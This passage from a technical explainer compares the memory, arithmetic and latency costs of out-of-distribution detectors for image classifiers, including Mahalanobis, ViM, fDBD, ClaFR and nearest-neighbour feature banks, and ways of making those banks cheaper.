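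Some Mahalanobis detectors compute a distance at several layers and add the results with fitted weights. Each layer needs its own means and precision matrix, as in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*. The four stages of ResNet-50 have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. If the detector averages each channel over the image, the means and precision matrices for all four stages contain 9.4 million numbers, or 37.6 MB. That is only one and a half times the memory for the last stage alone, because the earlier stages have fewer channels and the size of a precision matrix grows with the square of the number of channels.

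The averaging is essential. The first stage produces 802,816 values per image, and a precision matrix for all of them would take 2.6 TB.

The benefit of using more layers depends on the model. Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights using slightly altered images as stand-ins for OOD data. On RegNetY-16GF, combining layers lowered the FPR95 of the unnormalised distance from 79.2% to 55.3%, but normalising the last layer's features lowered it to 41.9% and took less work. On ViT-Tiny, a small transformer trained on CIFAR-100, combining layers did better, with an FPR95 of 29.2% compared with 46.7% for the normalised last layer.

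Other multi-layer detectors avoid large matrices. Dadalto and colleagues project each layer's features onto the class means, weight the projections by the class probabilities and compare the resulting sequence of numbers with a typical sequence from training. They describe the memory overhead as negligible because their method stores no covariance matrices. That is fair with few classes, but with 1,000 classes, the means for the four ResNet-50 stages and the logits take 19.4 MB, about half as much as the four-layer Mahalanobis detector.

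*XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) shrinks the vector itself. Its XOOD-M detector records only the largest and smallest value entering each activation layer and computes one Mahalanobis distance from the mean of these extremes, without class means. ResNet-50 has 49 such layers, which gives a vector of 98 numbers and a state of about 40 KB. However, finding the extremes takes two comparisons for each of about 9.6 million values per image, which is more operations than the precomputed Mahalanobis distance needs with its 25 MB of state. Accuracy also varies widely. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, XOOD-M separated house numbers with an AUROC of 99.3%, but for one trained on CIFAR-100 it reached only 43.1% on CIFAR-10 images, which is worse than guessing.

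### ViM: the part of a feature outside the main subspace

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the energy score with information that the logits may miss. Setup shifts the training features by a fixed origin o, calculated from the final layer's weights, and finds the directions in which they vary most. The first 1,000 directions form the principal subspace. The remaining 1,048 form the residual subspace, where ID features have only small components. With these directions as the columns of a matrix R, the length of the residual is

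r(z) = ‖Rᵀ(z − o)‖

ViM multiplies r by a constant α, fitted so that αr is about as large as a typical largest logit. It then treats αr as the logit of an extra class and uses the softmax probability of that class as the OOD score. This probability equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(αr + E))), where E is the energy. It increases with αr + E, so ViM ranks inputs by the energy score plus a scaled residual.

The matrix R has 2,048 × 1,048 = 2,146,304 entries. Adding the 2,048 entries of o and the single number α gives 2,148,353 stored values, or 8.6 MB, which matches the row in Lee and colleagues' table. Their appendix gives 1,000 as the dimension of the null space, another name for the residual subspace, but the stored total matches the table only if 1,000 is the dimension of the principal subspace.

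The projection takes 2.15 million multiply-adds per image, or 4.3 million FLOPs. Subtracting o and computing the residual's length and the energy add about 8,000 operations. The total for a batch of 200 is 0.86 GFLOPs, which again matches the table. This is 0.05% of the forward pass, while the table gives 0.06%, apparently because of rounding.

R grows with d² if the principal subspace stays at 1,000 dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, r² equals the squared length of z − o minus the squared length of its projection onto the principal subspace, so the detector can store the axes of whichever subspace is smaller. Storing the principal axes instead of R saves only 5% at d = 2,048, but at d = 4,096 it reduces 12.7 million stored numbers to 4.1 million. The drawback is another subtraction of nearly equal numbers when the residual is small.

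ViM needs a third of the memory and arithmetic of the precomputed Mahalanobis detector, but its accuracy is uneven. In the RegNetY-16GF test, it had a better AUROC than the energy score it contains (87.6% against 85.5%) but a worse FPR95 (56.6% against 38.3%). When Lee and colleagues applied blur, noise and other corruptions to both ID and OOD images, ViM's AUROC fell to 30.3%, while the energy score's was 76.2%. ViM's residual is measured against clean training images, so it also responds to changes in image quality.

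### fDBD: distances to decision boundaries

fDBD, the fast decision-boundary detector by Liu and Qin, uses the final layer as its description of the training data. It estimates how far a feature would have to move before the model changed its prediction. Let ŷ be the predicted class and w_c the final-layer weights of class c. Features for which classes ŷ and c have equal logits form a flat surface, and the distance from z to that surface is

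D_c(z) = (f_ŷ − f_c) / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖

This is a lower bound on the distance to the region where the model predicts c, because a third class may still have a higher logit beyond the surface. The bound is exact for the nearest surface. TriScore's boundary score uses a similar ratio.

ID features tend to lie farther from the boundaries than OOD features. Liu and Qin also found that the average distance grows as a feature moves away from the mean μ_train of the training features, for ID and OOD inputs alike. They therefore divide by that deviation:

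regularised distance = average of D_c(z) over all c ≠ ŷ, divided by ‖z − μ_train‖

A small value indicates an OOD input, so its negative serves as the OOD score.

The forward pass has already produced the logits. The norms ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖ depend only on the trained weights, so they can be computed once during setup and stored in a table. Scoring an input then takes a subtraction, a division and an addition per class, plus three operations per feature for the deviation from the mean. The total is about 3C + 3d = 9,000 operations, roughly as many as GEN uses, and is consistent with the O(C + d) that Liu and Qin state. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin measured no increase in latency over MSP.

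The table that makes this speed possible has C(C − 1) = 999,000 entries and takes up 4.0 MB. Storing each distance only once would halve that, since ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖ is the same in both directions. The size grows with the square of the number of classes, reaching 400 MB at 10,000 classes. Without a table, the detector would compute the dot products of w_ŷ with all the other weight vectors for every input. In the reference configuration this takes about 4.1 million FLOPs, or 0.05% of the forward pass. That is about 450 times as much arithmetic as with the table, but it is still little enough that a system with many classes and little memory can do without one.

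Liu and Qin say fDBD needs no auxiliary models, meaning models built from training features. The detector fits no covariance matrix and keeps no feature bank, but it does need μ_train, the mean of the training features. The mean takes only 8 KB, so access to the training data matters more than storage. Someone without the training set can estimate the mean from ID validation images. With 5,000 independent images, the typical error in the estimate is 1/√5,000, or 1.4%, of the typical distance between a feature and the mean.

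fDBD needs less arithmetic than ViM or the Mahalanobis detector, and it also had the lowest average FPR95 of the three in Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 comparison on ResNet-18. The averages were 31.1% for fDBD, 32.2% for ViM and 36.4% for the Mahalanobis detector.

### ClaFR: a subspace from the classifier's weights

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove the need for training features altogether. Their detector, ClaFR, applies a singular value decomposition to the final layer's weight matrix. This finds the directions in feature space to which the logits respond, in order of strength. ClaFR keeps the strongest m directions, enough to account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values, as the columns of a matrix U. It divides each feature by its length and measures how much of it lies in the subspace:

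S(z) = ‖Uᵀz‖ / ‖z‖

ID features tend to keep more of their length in this projection, so a short projection indicates an OOD input. Since all features have length 1 after the division, ranking inputs by the length of the projection is equivalent to ranking them by the length of the residual.

With 1,000 classes, the weight matrix has at most 1,000 such directions. U therefore has at most 2,048,000 entries, and the projection takes at most 4.1 million FLOPs, no more than the final layer takes. Wang and colleagues report about 12 MiB of storage and 0.012 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics processor. In 32-bit floats, U takes at most 7.8 MiB, so the reported 12 MiB must include other data or use a wider number format. ClaFR's average FPR95 was 41.8%, compared with 50.8% for energy and 68.4% for ViM, on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class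 together in feature space.

ClaFR can also compute Uᵀz from the 1,000 logits instead of the 2,048 features, using at most 1 million multiply-adds and 4 MB of state. Each direction in U comes from the weight matrix, so the component of z along it equals a weighted sum of the logits, after subtracting the final layer's biases, divided by a singular value. The only other information ClaFR needs from the feature vector is its norm.

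## Why nearest-neighbour detectors become expensive as data grow

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vector of every training example instead of a summary of them. An exhaustive search compares each input with every stored vector, so the stored state and the work per input are both proportional to N, the number of training examples. With ResNet-50 and ImageNet, both are about 420 times as large as for the precomputed Mahalanobis detector.

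### The method step by step

The detector that Sun and colleagues proposed has two setup steps and three scoring steps.

1. Run every training image through the network and divide each feature by its length, so that all features have length 1.
2. Store all N normalised features in the feature bank.
3. For a new input, normalise the feature from the ordinary forward pass and compute its Euclidean distance to each of the N stored vectors.
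4. Take the k-th smallest distance as the OOD score.
5. Reject the input if the score exceeds the threshold λ.

The images used to set λ must not be in the bank, because a stored image's nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero, which would make its score too low.

The method depends on normalising the features. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so unnormalised ID features can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

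"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" tests ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and selects 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. One thousand images make up most of an ImageNet class's training set. If the classes form separate clusters, an input therefore gets a low score only when most of a class lies close to it, so a few stray training images near an OOD input cannot give it a low score.

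The choice of k has little effect on scoring time. Computing 1.28 million distances takes billions of operations, while a selection algorithm can then find the 1,000th smallest in a few million comparisons, without sorting them all. Sun and colleagues found that search speed hardly changed for k below 1,000.

### Why people accept the cost

The nearest-neighbour method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of the features, whereas the Mahalanobis detector assumes a Gaussian for each class. If the photographs of one class fall into two clusters, perhaps because half were taken indoors and half outdoors, the class mean lies in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis detector gives its lowest OOD score to a feature at that mean. A nearest-neighbour detector gives the same feature a higher score because no training examples are nearby. Sun and colleagues applied the Henze–Zirkler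 test of normality to the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level.

On a conventionally trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet as ID data, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis detector. The energy score, which stores nothing, had an FPR95 of 58.4% but a better AUROC than the nearest-neighbour detector (86.2% compared with 84.4%). Nearest neighbours had a clearer advantage on a network trained with a contrastive loss, where FPR95 was 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same features.

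The advantage does not carry over to every network. On RegNetY-16GF, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 84.8% for nearest neighbours and 38.3% for energy. They also measured an AUROC of only 66.7% for the nearest-neighbour detector against iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, compared with 99.4% on the RegNet that Gursoy and Mansard used. The detector's accuracy on the actual network is worth checking before building a system around a large feature bank.

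### Counting the state and the arithmetic

The bank in the reference configuration holds 1,281,167 × 2,048 = 2,623,830,016 numbers. In 32-bit floats that is 10.5 GB, about 100 times the size of ResNet-50's weights.

Computing a Euclidean distance directly takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each stored number, or 7.9 GFLOPs for the whole bank. Normalisation allows a shortcut. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

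‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b

so the smallest distance belongs to the largest dot product, which is also the cosine similarity. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, use this equivalence to replace the distance calculation with a single matrix multiplication. The detector needs one multiply-add per stored number:

2Nd = 2 × 1,281,167 × 2,048 = 5.25 GFLOPs per input

This is 64% of a forward pass. The total for a batch of 200 is 1,049.53 GFLOPs.

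Lee and colleagues' table gives the same figures: 1,049.53 GFLOPs per batch, 64.17% of a forward pass, 2,623,830,016 stored values and 10,495.32 MB. The exact match shows that they counted only the dot products, not the selection of the k-th neighbour, which is a small omission.

Other networks need banks of different sizes for the same images. Gursoy and Mansard give sizes from 3.9 to 15.5 GB for their four ImageNet networks, which corresponds to feature lengths from 768 to about 3,000.

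### Why the arithmetic understates latency

The fast memory on a graphics chip typically holds tens of megabytes, so a 10.5 GB bank has to stay in the card's larger, slower main memory, and every search has to read it again from there. A search therefore takes at least as long as the size of the bank divided by the memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes the main memory can deliver per second. Faster arithmetic cannot reduce this minimum.

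This example uses a graphics card that reads 1 TB per second and sustains 20 trillion FLOPs per second, both round numbers for illustration. Some data-centre cards read several terabytes per second, which shortens the read times in proportion.

| | One input | Batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Data read from the bank | 10.5 GB | 10.5 GB |
| Minimum time for reading | 10.5 ms | 10.5 ms |
| Arithmetic | 5.25 GFLOPs | 1,050 GFLOPs |
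| Minimum time for arithmetic | 0.26 ms | 52 ms |
| Minimum time per input | 10.5 ms | 0.26 ms |

With a single input, the card spends 10.5 ms reading the bank and only 0.26 ms on arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time. In a batch of 200, the card can read each stored vector once and use it for all 200 inputs. The reading time per input falls to 0.05 ms, and arithmetic becomes the limiting factor.

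Increasing the batch size reduces the minimum time per input only up to a batch of 40. Each stored number takes up 4 bytes and contributes 2 FLOPs per input, so a batch of B inputs requires B/2 FLOPs for every byte read. The card in the example can do 20 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, so the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when B is 40.

For a single image, ResNet-50's forward pass is limited by arithmetic because its weights are small. Reading the 102 MB of weights takes 0.1 ms, while the 8.2 GFLOPs of arithmetic take 0.41 ms. The search therefore has a minimum time about 25 times that of the network, even though it needs less arithmetic. In practice the ratio is lower, since the many small layers of a network rarely keep a card fully busy with one image. For a batch of 200, the minimum times are 52 ms for the search and 82 ms for the network, a ratio of 64%, which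 matches the ratio of their FLOP counts. The FLOP count is therefore a reasonable guide to the overhead for large batches but not for single inputs.

The inputs in a batch can share one read of the bank only if the program computes their distances together. A program that handles one input at a time reads the bank 200 times, which takes at least 2.1 seconds per batch. Computing the distances together takes another 1.0 GB of memory if the program stores all 200 × 1,281,167 of them before selecting the neighbours.

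Batching also delays results, because images must wait for the batch to fill. If 100 images arrive per second, collecting 200 takes two seconds, far longer than the 10.5 ms needed to search for one image. Searching for each image as it arrives would create a backlog, because the card can handle at most 95 such searches per second. A batch of 10 avoids both the long wait and the backlog, because it fills in a tenth of a second and the search for all 10 images still needs only one 10.5 ms read of the bank.

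### How the cost grows

The next table applies the same calculation to four banks, still at 1 TB per second. The last two are hypothetical.

| Bank | Stored vectors, N | Feature length, d | Size | FLOPs per input | Minimum read time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 512 | 102 MB | 51 million | 0.1 ms |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,281,167 | 2,048 | 10.5 GB | 5.2 billion | 10.5 ms |
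| 100 million images | 100,000,000 | 1,024 | 410 GB | 205 billion | 0.41 s |
| 1 billion images | 1,000,000,000 | 768 | 3.1 TB | 1.5 trillion | 3.1 s |

The ImageNet bank is about 100 times the size of the CIFAR-10 bank, because it has 26 times as many vectors and each is four times as long. With a billion images in the bank, one search takes as much arithmetic as 187 forward passes of ResNet-50, even with shorter features. A Mahalanobis detector with 1,000 classes and features of length 768 would still take up only 5.4 MB.

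Sun and colleagues write that approximate nearest-neighbour search takes milliseconds even in a database of billions of images. Their own experiments compare each input with every stored vector, using the flat index of Faiss, a library for vector search. For a billion ResNet-50 feature vectors, this exact search would read 8.2 TB, which takes 8.2 seconds at 1 TB per second. Subsampling, compression and approximate indexes shorten the search by reading fewer bytes.

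### Copies, shards and retained data

The bank uses memory that the model could otherwise use. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on RTX 3090 and 4090 cards, which have 24 GB each, so the ImageNet bank would take up more than 40% of a card's memory. On an older card with 11 GB, it would leave almost no room for the network and its working memory. The operator then has to use smaller batches, buy a larger card or move the bank to the server's ordinary memory. If the server's memory delivers 100 GB per second, a search for one input takes at least 105 ms.

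Each server that scores inputs independently needs its own copy of the bank. Twenty servers running ResNet-50 together hold about 2 GB of model weights and 210 GB of bank copies. A shared search service avoids the copies but adds a network request to every score, and if the service fails, none of the servers can score inputs.

A bank that doesn't fit on one card has to be split into shards. With 80 GB cards, the 410 GB bank needs at least 6 cards and the 3.1 TB bank at least 39, not counting space for the model. To score an input, the system sends its feature to every card. Each card searches its shard and returns the k smallest distances, and the system merges these lists to find the k-th smallest overall. Each card has to return k distances because all k nearest neighbours might be in its shard. With k = 1,000 and 39 cards, the system merges 39,000 distances, which take up only 156 KB.

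The cards read their shards in parallel, which cuts the minimum read time for the largest bank from 3.1 seconds to 79 ms. The total work stays the same, but each input now occupies 39 cards, and its score is ready only when the slowest card has finished.

The bank also stores a separate vector for each training image, whereas a class mean combines the features of a whole class. This is the kind of storage that led Zhang and colleagues to warn about privacy attacks. Deleting the original images does not delete their vectors, so an operator who has to remove one person's photographs must know which vectors came from them and delete those from every copy of the bank.

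### When every position in an image is a query

The examples so far need one search per image. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and its OOD detector has to show where in the image the unfamiliar object is. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) applies nearest neighbours to this problem in driving scenes. The method takes the grid of features from an inner layer of the network and searches the bank separately for each position. Each position's score is the average distance to its three nearest stored features. The combined version, cDNP, enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image, scales these scores and the energy scores for each pixel to a common range, and adds them.

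Most of the tested networks turn an image of 1,280 × 720 pixels into a grid of 45 × 80 positions, so each image requires 3,600 searches. The table gives the amount of arithmetic per image for the three bank sizes that were timed, calculated from the grid sizes and feature lengths. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, MiT and ViT are transformers, and the final letters and numbers in each name give the size of the model.

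| Network | Searches per image | Feature length | 1,000 stored features | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,600 | 1,024 | 7.4 GFLOPs | 74 GFLOPs | 737 GFLOPs |
| ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S | 3,600 | 384 | 2.8 GFLOPs | 28 GFLOPs | 276 GFLOPs |
| MiT-B2 | 920 | 512 | 0.9 GFLOPs | 9.4 GFLOPs | 94 GFLOPs |

Galesso and colleagues measured search times with an exhaustive Faiss index on an RTX 2080 Ti. As expected from the counts, ResNet-50 took the longest, ConvNeXt and ViT took the same time, and MiT was the fastest. ResNet-50 has the longest features and the larger grid. MiT's features are longer than ConvNeXt's, but its grid has only about a quarter as many positions.

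Searching even a small bank takes a lot of computation here. The 100,000 ResNet-50 features take up only 410 MB, but searching them takes 737 GFLOPs per image. The network's own convolutions take about 150 GFLOPs for an image of this size, not counting the segmentation layers.

Memory bandwidth matters much less than in the single-input case, because the 3,600 positions are processed as a batch. The card in the earlier example would read the 410 MB in 0.4 ms and then take 37 ms to do the arithmetic. A camera delivering 30 images per second leaves 33 ms per image, so the search alone would take too long.

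The network that needs the most computation gained the least accuracy. Galesso and colleagues tested cDNP on RoadAnomaly, a set of road photographs with animals and other unexpected objects. They measured average precision, which summarises how well the score singles out anomalous pixels across all thresholds. Compared with the energy score alone, cDNP raised average precision from 28.6% to 33.6% on ResNet-50 and from 56.4% to 79.8% on ViT-S, which needs less than 40% of ResNet-50's arithmetic.

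Accuracy was still improving at a million stored features, but Galesso and colleagues considered the computation needed for inference less attractive at that size. Those million features are only a sample, as three thousand training images with 3,600 positions each would give 10.8 million. Searching all of them with ViT-S would take about 30 trillion FLOPs per image.

The shortcut for normalised features needs a small change in this setting. In a test with the larger ViT-B, replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity lowered average precision from 85.8% to 80.7%, so the lengths of these features seem to carry useful information. The detector can still use dot products, because

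‖t − r‖² = ‖t‖² + ‖r‖² − 2t·r

for an image feature t and a stored feature r. Setup can compute ‖r‖² once for each stored vector, which adds only one number per vector to the bank.

### Dictionaries that change during use

OODD, the detector by Yang and colleagues, adds a second, much smaller bank called the OOD dictionary. While the system runs, the detector fills it with the features of test inputs that look most unlike the training data. The score is the input's similarity to its fifth most similar entry in the dictionary, minus its similarity to its k-th most similar training feature. This makes an unfamiliar kind of object easier to recognise after the detector has seen a few examples of it.

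The dictionary for ImageNet has a queue of 2,048 test features and a fixed set of 128 artificial outliers, made from crops of training images on which the model had low confidence. When the queue is full, a new feature can enter only if it looks more OOD than the least OOD-looking entry, which it then replaces. Together, these vectors take up 18 MB.

Nearly all of OODD's storage and computation comes from the training features. The detector crops each training image several times, keeps the crop on which the model is most confident, and stores the features of the half of these crops with the highest confidence in each class. Lee and colleagues list its state at 1,316,374,528 values, or 5.3 GB. The stored features and the 2,176 dictionary vectors account for all but 2,048 of these values, and the remaining 2,048 are probably the scores that order the queue. OODD needs 526.55 GFLOPs per batch,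 or 2.6 GFLOPs per image, which is 32% of a forward pass and half as much as the full bank needs.

Yang and colleagues timed the step from features to final scores on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. It took 10.1 seconds for a detector with half the bank, compared with 30.2 seconds for the original nearest-neighbour detector. Halving the bank explains a factor of about two, and much of the remaining speedup probably comes from replacing the Faiss index with a matrix multiplication on the graphics processor.

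On the full ImageNet benchmark, OODD lowered FPR95 from 34.1% to 27.6% for OOD images that differ clearly from the training classes, but made almost no difference for similar ones (71.4% against 70.9%).

The changing dictionary makes it harder to run several copies of the detector. Each server fills its queue with features from the inputs it receives, so two servers can give the same image different scores. Keeping the queues identical would require the servers to exchange features continually. To reproduce an earlier decision, an operator also needs a saved copy of the queue as it was when the decision was made.

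## Making nearest-neighbour detectors cheaper

A nearest-neighbour detector can keep fewer features, store each one in fewer bytes or search only part of the bank. It can also replace the bank with fitted statistics of a fixed size. The table gives the computational requirements for ImageNet and ResNet-50.

| Option | Stored state | Data read for one input | Arithmetic per input |
|---|---|---|---|
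| Full bank, exhaustive search | 10.5 GB | 10.5 GB | 5.2 GFLOPs |
| Random 1% of the bank | 105 MB | 105 MB | 52 MFLOPs |
| One prototype per class | 8.2 MB | 8.2 MB | 4.1 MFLOPs |
| Full bank in 16-bit floats | 5.2 GB | 5.2 GB | 5.2 GFLOPs |
| Product quantization, 64 bytes per vector | 84 MB | 84 MB | 82 million lookups and additions |
| Inverted lists, 16 of 4,096 searched | 10.5 GB | 75 MB | 37 MFLOPs |
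| HNSW graph, 64 links per vector, k = 1,000 | 10.8 GB | up to 0.5 GB | up to 0.3 GFLOPs |
| Kernel PCA, 4,096 random features | 67 MB | 67 MB | 34 MFLOPs |

Each of these changes alters the scores, so the operator must reset the threshold after each one. Resetting it restores the 95% acceptance rate for ID images, however badly the new score separates them from OOD images. To detect any loss of accuracy, the operator must compare the FPR95 or AUROC of the modified detector with that of the exact one, which requires some stand-in OOD images.

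### Random subsampling

The easiest option is to store a random sample of the training features, which cuts memory and search time in the same proportion. Sun and colleagues kept the features of 1% of ImageNet's training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Bank | k | FPR95 | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100% | 1,000 | 54.68% | 84.37% | 10.31 ms |
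| Conventional | 1% | 10 | 54.32% | 84.59% | 7.04 ms |
| Contrastive | 100% | 1,000 | 38.47% | 90.91% | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive | 1% | 10 | 39.18% | 90.55% | 7.04 ms |

MSP also took 7.04 ms, so searching the small bank added no measurable time. The smaller bank's slightly better FPR95 on the conventional network is probably due to chance. Sun and colleagues also tried samples of 10% and 50%, with five random seeds, and found the best achievable FPR95 was about the same at every size.

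The results hold up because k shrinks in proportion to the bank. The distance to the k-th neighbour estimates the radius of a ball around the input that contains a share k/N of the training distribution. That share is 0.078% for both banks, so both estimate the same radius. The threshold in Sun and colleagues' theoretical analysis also depends on k and N only through their ratio. If k stayed at 1,000, the ball would contain 7.8% of the smaller bank, equal to all the images from 78 classes, and the score would reveal little about the nearest class.

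The smaller sample makes the estimate noisier. The true share of the distribution inside the ball varies from sample to sample with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√k, which is 3% for k = 1,000 and 32% for k = 10. The distance varies much less. If the features around an input vary in m directions, the share inside the ball grows roughly as the m-th power of the radius, so the relative error of the distance is about 1/(m√k). With m = 20 and k = 10, that is 1.6%. Two servers with different random samples would still give the same image slightly different scores, so all servers should hold the same sample.

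Keeping only a random sample of the training images affects rare classes most. In a 1% sample, a class with 100 training images keeps one on average and has a 37% chance of keeping none. With k = 10, the tenth neighbour of an input from that class then has to come from another class, so the detector gives familiar inputs high out-of-distribution scores. Even in ImageNet, with about 1,281 images per class, about 18% of classes would keep fewer than 10 images in a 1% sample, and 28% would keep none in a 0.1% sample.

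Average FPR95 doesn't reveal this problem, because the detector can still accept 95% of all ID images while rejecting most of those from a few classes. Per-class rejection rates would show it, but 5,000 ImageNet validation images include only about five per class, so the operator has to pool the rarest classes. Sampling the same share of each class removes the variation between classes of equal size, and setting a minimum number per class also protects the rare ones. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* used 50 to 100 images from each ImageNet class, limited the nearest-neighbour search to the predicted class, and measured an overhead of less than 5% over the energy score.

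In *From Global to Local*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2023) sampled within classes to speed up their detector, MODE. MODE compares one feature of the whole image and five features of image regions, so it has more to search than the original method. The results below are for a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 as ID data, on an RTX 3090.

| Share of each class kept | k | Time per image | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
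| 100% | 50 | 1.51 ms | 50.5% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 30 | 0.74 ms | 52.8% | 87.7% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.25 ms | 53.2% | 87.2% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.12 ms | 54.1% | 86.8% |

Keeping 5% of the training images made the detector more than 12 times as fast but raised FPR95 by 3.6 points, a larger loss than Sun and colleagues saw at 1%. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so 5% leaves 25. The choice of k may also have contributed. Reducing k from 50 to 10 raised it from 10% of the images in a full class to 40% of those in a reduced one. Keeping the ratio at 10% would have required a k of 2 or 3.

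### Coresets and prototypes

A greedy coreset is a subset of the training features selected by distance instead of at random. The algorithm starts with one feature and repeatedly adds the feature farthest from those already chosen until the coreset reaches the desired size. The coreset saves as much memory and search time as a random sample of the same size, and it covers unusual regions of the training data that a random sample might miss.

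The rule picks isolated features early, including those of mislabelled or corrupted images, and any OOD input near one of them can get a low score. It also spreads the chosen features evenly, so the coreset no longer shows where the training data are dense. The ratio k/N therefore no longer has the same meaning, and the operator has to retune k.

Galesso and colleagues compared random sampling with a greedy coreset and with a coreset built separately for each class. They used two networks for road scenes, banks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 features, and three random seeds. The ranking depended on the network and the size of the bank, but with enough features all three methods did about equally well. For a million features, they tested only random sampling because selecting a coreset took too long.

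They chose the per-class coreset for their other experiments, partly because it is faster to build. Each newly chosen feature is compared only with features of the same class, so with 10 equal classes the selection takes about a tenth of the work. Earlier research on spotting defects in manufactured products had found that coresets worked much better than random samples. Galesso and colleagues point out that images of these products show a single kind of object and vary less than street scenes. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable first choice for varied data, and a coreset is worth trying if the sample has to be very small.

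Storage can be reduced further by keeping only the mean feature of each class, called a class prototype, so ImageNet needs only 1,000 stored vectors. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, took up 18.7 MB alone, 18.8 MB with prototypes and 229.7 MB with a feature bank. Nearest neighbours took 26% longer than the energy score, and prototypes took 4% longer.

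The paper used the scores to find the right orientation of rotated and distorted images, so its accuracy results are only indirect evidence about OOD detection. A prototype score did best on one of four datasets, and nearest-neighbour scores did best on the other three. Like the Mahalanobis detector, prototypes give scores that are too high to ID images from a class with two clusters, which shows up in the rejection rates by class. Running k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres, on each class separately can supply several prototypes per class. Ten per class would take 82 MB, nearly as much as a 1% random sample.

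### Storing each feature in fewer bytes

Converting the bank from 32-bit to 16-bit floats halves its size and the time needed to read it. Each number changes by at most about 0.05%, and over 2,048 dimensions these errors largely cancel, so the effect on detection should be negligible. However, if the software also adds up the products in 16 bits, the sums lose precision and many inputs end up with identical scores. Adding them up in 32 bits prevents this.

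Shortening the vectors saves both memory and arithmetic. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017) used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each ResNet feature vector to 128 numbers. The same reduction would shrink the ImageNet bank to 656 MB. But it is risky for a detector, because PCA discards the directions in which training features vary least, and ViM uses those directions to recognise OOD inputs. An input that differs from the training data mainly in those directions would get a low score.

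The effect of feature length also depends on the network. When Galesso and colleagues trained networks with features of different lengths, shorter features improved detection with ConvNeXt, but the vision transformer ViT did best at its default length.

Product quantization compresses much more. To store a 2,048-dimensional vector in 64 bytes, it works as follows.

1. Cut every training vector into 64 chunks of 32 numbers.
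2. For each chunk position, run k-means to find 256 typical chunks, called centroids.
3. Replace each chunk with the number of its nearest centroid, which fits in one byte.

The codes for all of ImageNet take up 82 MB, and the centroids another 2.1 MB. Together they take up less space than a 1% sample, even though every training image still has an entry.

The detector can search the compressed vectors directly. For each input, it computes the squared distance from each of the input's 64 chunks to the 256 centroids for that position and stores the results in a table of 16,384 numbers. The approximate squared distance to any stored vector is the sum of 64 table entries. Scoring takes 82 million lookups and additions instead of 2.6 billion multiply-adds. The time saved can be proportionally smaller, because the lookups read from scattered places in memory, whereas graphics processors are built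 for regular multiplication. On the processors that Johnson and colleagues used, the table for a 64-byte code fitted into the fast memory only with 16-bit entries.

The price is an error in every distance. For an input chunk q, a stored chunk x and its centroid μ,

‖q − x‖² − ‖q − μ‖² = (x − μ) · (x + μ − 2q)

The error therefore depends on how far the centroid is from the stored chunk and how far the input is from both. K-means reduces only the distance between x and μ. OOD inputs tend to lie farther from the training features, so their distances can have larger errors.

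Computing distances from compressed codes adds errors that can lower OOD scores. The smallest distances tend to be those that the errors have made too small, so the k-th smallest distance comes out too low. Resetting the threshold corrects for this on ID inputs, but if the errors are larger for OOD inputs, their scores fall further and FPR95 rises. Longer codes reduce the errors but use more memory.

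### Inverted lists

An approximate index leaves the vectors unchanged and searches only some of them. An inverted-list index uses k-means to divide the bank into groups, each with a centroid. For each input, the detector finds the nearest centroids and searches only their groups.

With 4,096 lists of equal length, each list holds about 313 of the 1,281,167 ImageNet features. Searching 16 lists takes 4,096 comparisons with centroids and about 5,000 with stored vectors, or about 9,100 in all instead of 1.28 million. Real lists differ in length, and inputs tend to fall into the longer ones, so the average number of comparisons is somewhat higher. This saves time but not memory, because the whole bank must still be stored there.

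The search misses any neighbour that belongs to another list. The distances it computes are exact, so missing neighbours can only increase the k-th distance, which makes ID inputs near the border between lists look more unusual than they are. At the old threshold, the detector would reject too many ID images. It needs a higher threshold to accept them, but then it also accepts more OOD images.

A large k makes misses more likely. For k = 1,000, the searched lists must contain all 1,000 nearest neighbours, which is a fifth of the vectors in the 16 lists. Three lists would hold only about 940 vectors, too few to include a thousandth neighbour.

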